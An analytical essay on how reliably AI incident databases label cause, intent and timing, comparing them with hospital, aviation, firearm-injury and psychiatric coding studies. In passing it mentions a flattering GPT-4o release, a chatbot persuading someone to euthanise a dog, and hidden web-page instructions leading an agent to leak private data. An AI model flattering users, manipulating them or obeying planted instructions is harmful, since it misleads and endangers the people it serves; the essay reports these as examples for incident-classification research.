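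A coder's choice of step affects both the cause label and the timing label, so one disagreement can show up in both. A coder who blames the hiring company's choice of data would probably record a human cause before deployment, while one who blames the low scores the system gave women would record an AI cause after deployment. In the repository, a risk like this could be grouped with the 14% of risks labelled AI, unintentional and post-deployment, or with the 3% labelled human, unintentional and pre-deployment.

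The definition of timing allows both readings. It refers to when the risk is presented as "occurring", but it describes pre-deployment risks as those that "arise" before the system is in use, such as vulnerabilities due to coding errors. A programmer may make a coding error years before it does any harm. Slattery and colleagues adapted the label from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which used a slightly different criterion, the stage at which the AI system became dangerous. By that criterion, a detector with badly chosen training images would have become dangerous before any school installed it.

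Deployment isn't always a single moment either. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing label is a simplification, because developers keep retraining and updating models that are already in use. For example, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The flaw came from training before that release, but people were already using earlier versions of GPT-4o. A coder who treats every update as a new deployment would choose "pre-deployment", while one who treats GPT-4o as a single product would choose "post-deployment".

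The labels on the database page seem to record when the harm happened. The page has 958 post-deployment incidents (97%) and 22 pre-deployment ones, whereas 13% of the risks in the repository are pre-deployment. If the model had dated each incident by when the fault arose, it would surely have labelled more than 22 of the 988 incidents pre-deployment, since bad training data and coding errors arise before deployment. Coders who follow the same convention will agree almost every time, but raw agreement is weak evidence of reliability when nearly all incidents get the same label, and the label gives little information about causes.

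### Why "other" nearly disappears

Slattery and colleagues used "other" for about a fifth to a third of risks, depending on which of the three labels they were assigning. On the AI Incident Database page, "other" is rare for all three labels.

| Label | "Other" in the risk repository | "Other" among 988 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 21% | 0.8% (8) |
| Intent | 30% | 1.2% (12) |
| Timing | 25% | 0.8% (8) |

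At the repository's rate of 21%, about 207 incidents would have "other" as their entity. Part of the gap comes from the texts being coded. A phrase such as "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" gives no entity, intention or time, while a news story usually gives all three. In the repository, 8% of risks are "other" on every label, which is about two fifths of those with "other" as their entity. These are probably vague phrases rather than descriptions of people and AI systems acting together. Slattery and colleagues also say that the frameworks they reviewed rarely discussed such interactions explicitly. The 21% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often causes are shared. It also has no reliability figure, because one person coded each risk and consulted the team where necessary.

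The database page's definition of "other" for the entity omits human-AI interaction, which may explain some of the rest, but it can't explain all of it. For timing, the page's definition of "other" includes risks that may occur both before and after deployment, and for intent it includes risks that may occur both intentionally and unintentionally. "Other" is still about as rare for those two labels as it is for the entity.

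The remaining explanation is how the labels are made. Besides the causal labels, Mylius's tool produces a confidence rating that reflects whether the reports contained enough information. If a report is unclear, the language model can choose "AI" and give that label a low confidence rating, whereas the repository's coders chose "other" or, if a risk's description said too little, left it uncoded. The database page does not show the confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell which of the 699 incidents attributed to AI had uncertain labels. Language models may also tend to choose a definite answer. Researchers could test the effect of the instructions by running the tool again and telling it to use "other" whenever both a person and a system contributed. If the number of incidents labelled "other" rose from 8 into the hundreds, the instructions would explain more of the gap than the incidents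 do.

### Finding causes and naming them

Hospital researchers have measured two parts of this task separately, finding the causes of an event and classifying each cause. Several of them used PRISMA, a method for analysing events that harmed patients or could have done so. The analyst writes the event at the top of a diagram, places its direct causes underneath, and keeps asking why each of those happened. The causes at the bottom are the root causes. The analyst then classifies each root cause as technical, organisational, human, patient-related or other, and assigns it to one of 20 subcategories.

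To test the method, Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, took 300 reports from 30 Dutch hospital units that experienced analysts had already worked through, and had them analysed again. On one half of the reports they compared the root causes that the two analyses had found. The descriptions agreed in 54% of cases, partly agreed in 17%, and did not agree at all in 29%. On the other half they compared how the analysts classified root causes. Kappa was 0.45 for the number of root causes, against 0.70 for their main category and 0.63 for their subcategory, according to Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*. (The first paper's abstract has 0.46 and 0.71.)

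These kappas are not strictly comparable, because a count and a category are different kinds of label. If one person finds two causes and another finds three, an ordinary kappa counts that as the same amount of disagreement as one cause against four. This problem does not affect the result for the descriptions, where two trained people using the same method on the same report came up with different root causes in more than a quarter of cases. Smits and colleagues still concluded that the method was reliable, and recommended more training in finding all the relevant causes.

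A second Dutch study found good agreement on the distinction most like the entity label. Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2009), in *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis*, gave test cases to safety committees in intensive care units for newborns and children. Kappa was 0.70 to 0.81 for whether a root cause was technical, organisational or human. It fell to 0.53 to 0.59 for the kind of human error, and to 0.40 to 0.47 for distinctions among errors in following rules. People can evidently tell a human cause from a technical one fairly well. Coders assigning the MIT entity label must also decide which cause counts, which is probably harder.

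The number of causes an analyst finds also depends on when the analyst stops asking why. In the emergency department study, Smits and colleagues stopped when they ran out of objective information and left out the reporters' guesses. *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards* also stopped when a cause lay outside the hospital. At Kenwood, nobody has publicly explained why the detector misread the bag, so an analyst who needs objective information would stop at the false alarm, a technical cause. With an internal log from Omnilert, the same analyst might have continued to an engineer's choice of training images, which is a human cause. An investigator who stopped at the edge of the school district would not have asked why the detector misread the bag.

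### When an investigation changes the label

Coders of AI incidents mostly work from early accounts, written before anyone has investigated. A small Swedish study, *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023), shows how this can affect the labels they choose. Two coders reviewed 37 incidents involving health software and decided whether a human or a technical factor had contributed, first from the description by the staff member who reported the problem and then from the manufacturer's findings.

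The coders agreed very well both before the investigation (kappa 0.86) and after it (0.85). Yet the label changed for 15 of the 32 incidents that had one at both stages. Eight changed from technical to human, six from human to technical, and one from human to both. In one case, a summary in a patient's record contained information about someone else. It looked like a human mistake, but the manufacturer found that the software had mixed up messages.

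Manufacturers have an interest in blaming users, so their findings are not a perfect standard. But the changes went in both directions, so self-interest probably does not explain most of them. Almost half of the individual labels changed, though the totals hardly show it. Technical factors went from 28 to 24 and human factors from 8 to 10. The sample is small, and software faults may be harder for staff to recognise than the causes of other incidents. Still, the reporters in Sweden had at least used the software themselves, while a coder with three news articles about an AI system usually knows less about what happened.

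### Reliability figures that leave out the causes

Researchers often measure agreement on the easier labels but not on causes. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) classified 300 investigations of serious incidents from 56 Australian health services. For 40 of them, two researchers independently labelled the type of incident, such as a fall or a medication error. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95 for the main type and 0.82 for a more detailed type.

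The study's main findings concern a different set of labels, the factors that contributed to each incident. Five researchers divided up the reports, and only one coded the factors in each. They met weekly to discuss unclear cases, such as how to tell an organisation's policies from local practices, and recorded their decisions in a codebook. They published no agreement coefficient for the factors. The finding that 47% of the factors concerned the people involved, rather than the organisation or equipment around them, therefore has much less support than the kappa of 0.95 might suggest. Even a high coefficient would not show where that emphasis on people came from, because the coders could only classify what the hospitals' investigators had written. In 70 of the 300 investigations, the investigators had identified no contributing factors.

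In the Dutch study *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012) used the World Health Organization's patient safety classification and let coders assign up to three types per report. The coders assigned 1,282 labels to just over 1,000 reports, and the results included all of them. But Cohen's kappa assumes one category per case, so the researchers calculated it only from the first, main category, and got 0.73. How well the coders agreed on whether to add a second or third label is unknown.

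### Aviation's mixed results

Aviation accident investigators have a scheme designed for chains of causes, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts such as a pilot's slip, the conditions that made them more likely, poor supervision, and influences from the wider organisation. An investigator can record causes at every level, and so does not have to choose between the pilot's error and the airline's training budget.

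Studies disagree about the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell had developed the system, and they also took part in the largest favourable test. That test, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), concluded that HFACS is reliable both between coders and for the same coder on different occasions. It asked 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day training workshops, to classify 95 causal factors already extracted from real cases, five for each of 19 categories. The participants therefore did not have to identify the causal factors themselves.

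Others had less success with real incident data. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports a test in military air traffic control in which both controllers and human factors specialists reached only low agreement on categories. Its author doubted that small organisations could use HFACS to code incidents reliably. Bruce Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, argued in a letter that the existing studies had too little data to support a claim of reliability. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding two less serious classes of ground accident in October 2015 because the military's version of HFACS was too unreliable.

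In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, three trained analysts applied HFACS to problems that observers had noted in operating rooms. Kappa was about 0.64 at both hospitals, which falls between these results. The studies with higher agreement tend to involve training and causes that someone has already written down, much as in the PRISMA work. The low agreement in air traffic control may have other explanations, such as categories that fit poorly, but it came from conditions more like those of an AI incident database.

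### One label or several

A single label makes incidents easy to count because the shares add up to 100% and every incident has the same weight. If researchers counted causes instead, one of Bowditch and colleagues' investigations with 14 contributing factors would count 14 times as much as an investigation with one, although the longer list may only reflect a more thorough author. Single labels are also easier to compare between years, and they avoid disagreement about how many causes to record, which was the weak point in the PRISMA study.

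These advantages depend on coders choosing the main cause in the same way. Without a shared rule, one coder may use "human" for the last person to act and another for whoever wrote the procedures, so a total that combines their labels is exact but has no clear meaning. The choice of label could also affect regulation. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks caused by humans through training requirements and risks caused by AI systems through technical standards. The database labels Kenwood "AI", which on this advice would call for a better detector. A better detector would have helped, but so would a rule about cancelled alerts, and a regulator who relied on the label would have no reason to consider such a rule.

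Ezell and colleagues prefer to record several factors, which may have different remedies. If hidden instructions on a web page cause an agent to leak private data, the developer can improve how the system screens its inputs, and someone else can block the page. The researchers accept that some factors fit two of their categories and advise analysts to use whichever category leads to a remedy. This advice is sensible for an investigator but less useful to someone counting incidents, because two analysts with different remedies in mind may both follow it and still classify the same factor differently.

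The MIT AI Risk Initiative has proposed a compromise in which a model would score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. For Kenwood, "AI" and "human" could both score highly. The scores would show which cases were close calls. But anyone who wanted to report the share of incidents in a category would have to choose a cut-off, and small differences in scores near it would change the result.

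A simpler option is to ask two yes-or-no questions: whether an AI system's error contributed to the harm, and whether a human decision did. For Kenwood, both answers are yes, and the coder does not have to rank the two causes. Smits and colleagues' emergency department data give an example of such counts. Human causes made up 60% of the 845 root causes, but 375 of the 522 events (72%) had at least one human cause. Organisational causes contributed to 36% of events and technical causes to 17%. These shares overlap because half of the events had more than one root cause. Coders would still need a rule about how far back to look, because a coder who goes back far enough will always find a human decision that contributed.

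## Deciding whether the harm was intended

A human decision can contribute to a harm that nobody wanted, so coders use the intent label to record whether the harm was intended. To choose a label, they need to know what somebody wanted or expected, which news reports often leave out. They also need to know whose expectations count, and whether that person must have expected the system's behaviour or the harm itself. Three schemes used for the AI Incident Database have different rules on these points, so a coder with the same view of the facts can label the same event differently under each scheme.

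### Three definitions of intent

Under CSET's first scheme, an incident is "deliberate or expected" if the AI system acted more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected. It is an "accident" if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly. According to the AI Incident Database, coders should use either label only if it is established or highly likely to be right, and otherwise choose "unclear". The labels depend on whether the system's behaviour was expected, so an incident can count as "deliberate or expected" even if nobody foresaw the harm.

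Under CSET's second scheme, coders record whether anyone "intentionally developed or deployed" the AI system to do the harm. If so, they also record whether the reported harm was the expected one or a different one. This test is much narrower because it depends on the system's purpose. The AI Incident Database page is slightly inconsistent, since the question covers both developing and deploying a system, but the explanation underneath covers only designing one to do harm.

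In the MIT scheme, Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of "an entity" pursuing a goal. The entity could be a person, a company or an AI system. Philosophers and criminal lawyers distinguish between aiming at a result and merely foreseeing it as a side effect, but the MIT wording seems to count both as intentional. The AI Incident Database page gives one example of a system that someone programmed to deceive people or to be biased. Its other example is a system that became biased because its training data were incomplete, but neither example covers a company that discovers the bias and keeps selling the product.

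### Applying the definitions to three cases

Li and colleagues describe several incidents in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate senior executives and defraud their companies. Suppose a scammer does this with an ordinary commercial video generator. The generator produced a convincing video, as both the scammer and the generator's maker would have expected, so the incident is "deliberate or expected" under CSET's first scheme. It is intentional under the MIT scheme because the victim's loss was the scammer's goal. The answer is less clear under CSET's second scheme. Nobody developed the generator to commit fraud, so the answer is "yes" only if the scammer counts as having deployed it.

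The definitions differ more over recommender systems. Jiao and colleagues count TikTok's promotion of suicide content to vulnerable teenagers as an incident. Suppose a platform's staff know that its recommender does this and leave it running because it keeps teenagers watching. The system is behaving as the company expects, so the code under CSET's first scheme is "deliberate or expected". The company built it to hold people's attention, so the answer under CSET's second scheme is "no". Under the MIT scheme, the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a coder who follows the wording would choose "intentional". Another coder might choose "unintentional", which is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, because the company did not want anyone to get hurt.

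At Kenwood High School, nobody developed or deployed the weapons detector to get a student handcuffed, so the answer under CSET's second scheme is clearly "no". The AI Incident Database's MIT label, "unintentional", is also reasonable. A school district that scans images from 7,000 cameras should expect some false alarms, but it would not expect police to respond to an alert that its own staff had cancelled. CSET's first scheme is harder to apply. Most coders would probably call the false alarm an accident, but a coder who believed the spokespersons' claim that the technology had worked as intended could choose "deliberate or expected", since the definition requires only that one responsible party expected the system's behaviour.

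| Case | CSET, first scheme | CSET, second scheme | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam with a commercial video generator | Deliberate or expected | Yes, if the scammer "deployed" the tool; otherwise no | Intentional |
| Recommender known to promote suicide content | Deliberate or expected | No | Intentional if foresight is enough; unintentional if the coder looks for an aim |
| False alarm at Kenwood High School | Accident, or expected if the coder accepts the spokespersons' account | No | Unintentional |

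For the recommender, the coders also need evidence of what the staff knew, which is the most important fact. Without leaked documents or testimony, all three coders would have to guess at it.

### Improper use and malicious use

Some researchers record the kind of misuse instead of assigning a general intent label. Li and colleagues define malicious use as a bad actor using generative AI to help harm others. They define improper use as using generative AI, without properly checking the output, for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards. They found 198 cases of malicious use and 23 of improper use among 499 incidents.

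A lawyer who files a brief without noticing that a chatbot invented the citations is a typical case of improper use. If the lawyer suspected the citations were false and filed the brief anyway, the case still fits the definition of improper use but begins to fit malicious use too. The classification depends on what the lawyer knew, which a court may establish months after the first news reports. The boundary between improper and malicious use was one of those on which the coders of children's incidents agreed least.

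Coders can sometimes avoid judging intent because the definition of malicious use lists particular acts, including fraud, defamation and nonconsensual sexualisation. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates and shared them in messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use. Some of the students may have meant it as a joke, but a coder who classifies the incident by the act doesn't need to know that. This makes agreement easier, although the label then reflects what people did more than what they intended.

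*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) uses the same two definitions in a survey that asked people which failures might explain events in scenarios about a fictional chatbot. It gave respondents a one-sentence definition of each kind of use and no examples of borderline cases.

### Why 4% and 42% are not comparable

CSET's coders marked 4 of 100 incidents as deliberate or expected. Under the MIT scheme, a language model labelled 416 of 988 incidents (42%) intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 "other". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview*, which covers more incidents, puts the intentional share at about half.

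These figures describe different sets of incidents. CSET's 100 incidents include nine involving self-driving, nine involving recommendation engines and eight involving facial recognition. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, 193 were classified under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline* attributes around half of its reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. A collection with more deepfakes will contain more intended harm under almost any definition of intent.

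Based on the definitions alone, we would expect the opposite result. In all three cases above, CSET's first definition is at least as easy to satisfy as MIT's, so coders who applied it literally should have found at least as many deliberate incidents in the same collection. CSET's coders may have read it less literally. They labeled only four incidents "deliberate or expected", so at least five of the nine that involved recommendation engines did not get that label. Either the companies that ran those systems did not expect the harm, or the coders reserved the label for something closer to malice.

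The two schemes also treat doubtful cases differently. CSET's coders marked 24 incidents "unclear". Even if all 24 had been deliberate, the share of deliberate incidents would have been 28%, so doubtful cases cannot explain the whole gap. Researchers could separate the effect of the definitions from that of the incidents by having the same people apply both schemes to the same 100 cases.

Li and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they compare their results with an earlier study. They found that malicious use was the most common failure, whereas the earlier study, of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because image and voice generators make impersonation easy. But the earlier researchers also used language models to assign their labels, so the labeling method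 may have contributed to the difference.

The MIT "intentional" label also covers more than obvious misuse. Of the 988 incidents, 283 fall under the database's domain for malicious actors and misuse. Even if all of these were intentional, at least 133 intentional incidents must belong to other domains, such as discrimination or privacy. Some are probably sexual deepfakes, and others may be cases like the recommender, in which a company foresaw a harm without aiming at it. Reading "42% intentional" as "42% malicious" would therefore combine deliberate misuse with harms that a company may only have foreseen.

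Coders using the MIT scheme are supposed to choose "other" when the intent is unclear. Slattery and colleagues, who avoided inferring intent, often chose "other", but the language model hardly ever did. If the reports often leave the intent unclear and a coder still puts almost no incidents under "other", the coder must be deciding the doubtful cases by some habit or rule. Researchers have not measured how such a habit or rule affects the coding of AI incidents, but they have measured its effect on hospital records of gunshot wounds.

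### Gunshot wounds at three US hospitals

When someone arrives at an American hospital with a gunshot wound, a medical records coder later assigns a code for how it happened. The code comes from ICD-10-CM, the US clinical version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. It records the weapon and the intent, which can be assault, accident, self-harm, legal intervention (such as a police shooting) or undetermined. Hospitals employ these coders mainly for billing, and the code for intent does not affect the bill.

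*Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (Miller, Azrael and colleagues, 2022) checked the intent codes of 1,227 patients treated for firearm injuries at two trauma centres in Boston and one in Seattle between October 2015 and December 2019. Researchers read each patient's medical record and assigned an intent using a detailed manual. At least two researchers judged each of 111 patients, and they disagreed about the intent for only six.

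The reviewers found 837 assaults and 168 accidents. The hospital codes showed 581 assaults and 432 accidents.

| Reviewers' verdict | Coded accident | Coded assault | Coded self-harm | Coded legal intervention | Coded undetermined | Conflicting codes | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 148 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 168 | 88% |
| Assault | 234 | 555 | 0 | 2 | 40 | 6 | 837 | 66% |
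| Self-harm | 9 | 0 | 111 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 124 | 90% |
| Legal intervention | 9 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 43 | 70% |
| Undetermined | 32 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 55 | 5% |
| Total | 432 | 581 | 119 | 32 | 55 | 8 | 1,227 | |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 96% | 93% | 94% | 5% | | | |

The hospital coders recognised most accidents, but they also recorded 234 assaults as accidents, so only about a third of their "accident" codes were right. When they recorded an assault they were nearly always right, but they missed a third of the assaults. Their codes matched the reviewers' verdicts for 69% of patients (a kappa of about 0.50), but these figures don't show that most of the errors were assaults recorded as accidents.

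The errors also changed the apparent racial makeup of people injured by accident. Among the patients with accident codes, 49% were white and 32% were Black. Among those the reviewers considered accidentally injured, 77% were white and 14% were Black. A public health official who relied on the hospital codes could misjudge both how many accidental shootings there were and who needed advice on safe gun storage.

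The reviewers could also have been wrong, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect standard exists. But trauma registrars, hospital staff whose job includes recording how injuries happened, mostly agreed with them. The registrars identified 96% of the assaults, and 93% of their accident labels matched the reviewers' verdicts. Registrars and reviewers might share the same biases, so Miller and colleagues also cite an earlier study, which found that patients with accident codes were nearly as likely to be arrested for violent crime after leaving hospital as patients with assault codes. That would be surprising if most of the accident codes were correct.

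### How much of the error comes from the default rule

A default rule determines which label coders use when a report does not make the intent clear. Under ICD-10-CM, coders must record an accident if the medical record leaves the intent unclear. Under its predecessor, ICD-9-CM, they had to record "undetermined".

The current rule does not seem to be the main cause of the incorrect accident codes, because they were almost as common before it took effect. Miller and colleagues examined codes from the Boston hospitals for January 2008 to September 2015, before the change, and found that only 38% of accident codes were correct, compared with 34% afterwards. The rule may have made coders worse at identifying assaults, since they identified 77% before the change and 66% afterwards. These comparisons are imperfect because the later figures include Seattle.

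The medical records provide a second way to estimate the rule's effect. In 439 of the assaults, the record contained an explicit description of violence, such as an account of a robbery or a reference to the shooter as an assailant. The rule does not apply to these cases, but hospital coders recorded 97 of them (22%) as accidents. They also recorded about a fifth of drive-by shootings as accidents. In the other 398 assaults, the reviewers inferred intent from circumstances, such as several people being wounded or the patient being shot while walking down the street. Hospital coders recorded 139 of these (35%) as accidents.

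In this breakdown, coders classified 236 assaults as accidents (two more than in the main table), and the rule could explain at most 139 of these errors, or 59%. Its real share is probably smaller. If coders would have miscoded 22% of the less explicit cases anyway, that accounts for about 88 of the 139, leaving only about 50 errors, roughly a fifth of the total, due to the rule. The estimate is rough because coders may be more careless when a record is vague, but it suggests that rewriting the rule would not prevent most of the errors.

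Miller and colleagues considered whether some coders misunderstood the categories. Under the coding rules, a bystander hit during a gunfight is the victim of an assault, but a coder might call the shooting an accident because the shooter was aiming at someone else. Coders of AI incidents face the same difficulty when a system built to harm one group injures another. CSET's second scheme deals with this by recording separately whether the harm was the expected one.

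Misunderstandings about bystanders would not explain why coders called explicit attacks accidents. Miller and colleagues thought it most plausible that some coders nearly always choose "accident" while others read the record, but they had no data on individual coders. Alternatively, every coder might make the mistake about a quarter of the time. Data on individual coders would distinguish the two explanations. If coders had fixed habits, some pairs would agree on nearly all explicit assaults and others on hardly any, whereas if everyone erred equally often and at random, every pair would agree on about 63%. Average agreement would be about 63% in either case (0.75² + 0.25²), so it could not distinguish them.

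### Ambulance records in North Carolina

A statewide comparison found even larger errors. In *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, Snyder, Ising and Waller (2024) read 8,584 ambulance records of firearm injuries from 2021 and 2022 and assigned an intent to each. They could link 3,401 of the records to an emergency department visit, and for these they compared the intent they had assigned with the hospital's code.

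The hospitals coded 58% of the linked visits as accidents and 14% as assaults. The researchers judged 10% of the full set of ambulance records to be accidents and 51% to be assaults. The hospitals correctly coded only 18% of the assaults and 22% of the self-harm cases, and only 19% of the visits they coded as accidents were accidents.

About a quarter of the linked visits had no firearm code, including some of the missed assaults. Miller and colleagues included only patients with a firearm code, so their figures leave out this kind of error. If missing codes were equally common for every intent, the North Carolina hospitals would have identified only about 24% of the assaults to which they gave a firearm code, compared with 66% in Boston and Seattle. Snyder and colleagues blame the default rule, but they did not compare explicit records with vague ones, so their study cannot show how much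 of the error comes from the rule and how much from inattention.

Their reference standard was also weaker. Only one person read most of the records, and the ambulance crew's account often depended on what the patient said. A man who shot himself by mistake might say he was hit in a drive-by shooting. The researchers also used the crews' own injury codes as evidence for their verdicts, so part of the high accuracy they report for those codes comes from comparing the codes with themselves. This circularity does not affect the comparison with the hospital codes in the same way, and it could hardly explain a gap this large.

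### How reliable injury codes are in general

Parts of an injury code other than intent are also difficult. Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, reviewed 27 studies, including the one by Miller and colleagues, and found a mean kappa of 0.672. This figure is the average of the mean kappas for seven kinds of injury.

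| Kind of injury | Mean kappa | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and pedestrian | 0.93 | 74% |
| Abuse | 0.82 | 56% |
| Poisoning | 0.74 | 84% |
| Spinal cord | 0.65 | 36% |
| Several types combined | 0.56 | 66% |
| Lower limbs | 0.54 | 54% |
| Self-harm, including undetermined intent | 0.48 | 36% |

Self-harm has the lowest kappa and transport injuries the highest. This is weak evidence that coders can tell whether a car hit someone more easily than whether the person stepped in front of it on purpose. The self-harm figure averages two nearly identical values, and the kappa for leg and foot injuries is almost as low, although those codes mostly don't require judging intent.

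Abuse is an exception, with a kappa of 0.82 that is among the highest in the review, even though coding it involves judging what somebody did to the patient. That kappa comes from a single study. On average, the codes missed 44% of abuse cases. The agreement and accuracy figures do not all come from the same records, so they cannot prove that coders agreed on wrong answers. They do show that codes for one kind of injury can have a high kappa and still miss many cases.

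### Deaths and other cases nobody could settle

Miller and colleagues' reviewers could not determine the intent for 55 patients, 36 because there was too little information and 19 because credible accounts conflicted. Hospital coders recorded 32 of these patients as accidents and only 3 as undetermined. The coders also used the "undetermined" code for 55 patients in total, but the reviewers classified 40 of those as assaults. Comparing only the totals would therefore have suggested perfect agreement.

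Intent remained unknown for 55 patients, of whom 12 (22%) died, compared with 8% of assault victims and 4% of people injured by accident. Half of the self-harm patients died, so some of the unexplained deaths may have been suicides. But only 9 of the 55 had head wounds, compared with more than half of the self-harm patients, and Miller and colleagues thought the group as a whole looked most like the assault victims. The death rate may also be high simply because patients who die often cannot tell anyone what happened.

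Defaulting to "accident" is therefore especially risky for deaths, because it records the harm as unintended for lack of a witness, when the person who could best explain what they meant to do is most likely to be missing. Snyder and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for death certificates when a patient had died at the scene and the ambulance record was inconclusive. The same difficulty could arise in AI incidents where someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, though chat logs may help if the company or the family releases them.

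### What a default rule gains and what it costs

Default rules are popular because they make coders agree. Suppose two coders label 100 incidents. In 60 of them, the reports show whether the harm was intended, and the coders always agree. Half of those 60 were intentional. Half of the other 40 were too, but the reports do not show which.

| Rule for the 40 unclear incidents | Agreement | Kappa | Labelled intentional | Wrong labels per coder |
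|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coder guesses at random | 80% | 0.60 | About 50 | About 20 |
| Label them all unintentional | 100% | 1.00 | 30 | 20 |
| Label them all unclear | 100% | 1.00 | 30, with 40 unclear | 0 |

The rule "unintentional if in doubt" raises kappa from 0.60 to 1.00 but, on average, doesn't increase the number of correct labels. It also lowers the published share of intentional incidents from about 50%, the true figure, to 30%, because its errors all label intentional incidents as unintentional, whereas the random errors it replaces cancelled out in the total. "Unclear if in doubt" gives the same perfect agreement with no false labels, but the reader learns only that between 30% and 70% of the incidents were intentional, because the reports don't support a narrower range.

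In 2024 the committee responsible for ICD-10-CM was considering two proposals to change the default intent for firearm injuries, one to "assault" and the other to "undetermined". Miller and colleagues had favoured "assault" because it is the most probable intent. A coder who has to guess will make the fewest errors by choosing the most common intent. Snyder and colleagues objected that this would replace one error with another. They noted that assaults made up 68% of cases in the three urban trauma centres but only 51% in their statewide data, and feared that inflated assault counts would further stigmatise communities already blamed for gun violence.

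The default applies only to injuries whose records leave the intent open, so the argument depends on how many of those injuries were assaults. Neither percentage settles this, because the share could be higher or lower than among all gunshot wounds. Miller and colleagues' finding that undetermined cases resembled assaults gives some support to their proposal, but it is based on 55 patients. Coding these injuries as "undetermined" avoids assuming an intent but makes the statistics less informative, and a careless coder could use that code as freely as "accident".

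Coders of AI incidents already use default rules for other labels. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The coders did not know whether the dog could have recovered, but they treated the decision as a mistake that seriously harmed the owner. The rule lets two people reach the same answer, but it makes the incidents look more harmful than the evidence shows.

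When a report doesn't state intent, the reason depends on the kind of incident. A coder can infer a scammer's intention from the scam, but evidence of what a company knew about its recommender is usually in internal documents that may never become public. A coder who chooses "unintentional" whenever knowledge is unproven will therefore label nearly all scams intentional and nearly all harms from companies' products unintentional. A second coder with the same habit would assign the same labels, even if many of the companies had known about the harm.

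## What raises agreement, and what only seems to

Default rules can make coders' labels match without making them more accurate. Researchers also try to raise agreement by writing sharper definitions, having coders discuss their disagreements, or adding more coders. Medical researchers have tested these three methods, and in some tests agreement rose among the people who worked together but hardly at all between them and anyone else.

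### Sharper definitions

Psychiatrists have the longest experience with this remedy. In the 1970s, researchers found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists did. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual, which listed explicit criteria for each disorder. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares kappas from before DSM-III with those from the trials of DSM-III and of the fifth edition, DSM-5.

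| Diagnosis | Before DSM-III (published 1974) | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 (bipolar I), 0.28 (major depression) |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalized anxiety) |

Researchers have changed how they test explicit diagnostic criteria since the DSM-III trials, as Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) explain in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. That may be part of the reason the criteria seem to have worked very well in 1980 and then stopped working. For a third of the patients in the DSM-III trials, two clinicians rated the same interview, so both heard the same answers. Many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and the researchers merged these diagnoses into broad groups, which are easier to agree on.

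In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They used their ordinary methods, and the researchers did not exclude patients with unclear symptoms or several disorders. The criteria for major depression were the same as in the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain the low kappa of 0.28. For generalized anxiety, the old and proposed criteria gave similar results. Agreement on the same definition could also differ widely between hospitals. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

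Agreement was good for some diagnoses under these conditions, including post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67) and major neurocognitive disorder (0.78), which covers dementia. Clear criteria can therefore support good agreement in ordinary practice, but a high kappa from selected cases and specially trained coders poorly predicts agreement elsewhere.

DSM-III also had precedence rules. A diagnosis of major depression, for example, ruled out a separate diagnosis of generalized anxiety. Later editions dropped many of these rules because the rules discarded useful clinical information. Clinicians could then disagree about how many disorders to record. Regier and colleagues describe how one clinician might diagnose a patient with four disorders while another decides that post-traumatic stress explains all the symptoms, so that they agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three.

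A codebook for AI incidents could have a similar rule, such as coding the cause as "human" whenever someone deliberately used an AI system to do harm. Coders would then probably agree on most deepfakes and scams. But the published figures would no longer show how much the AI system contributed, so the database would need a separate label for that.

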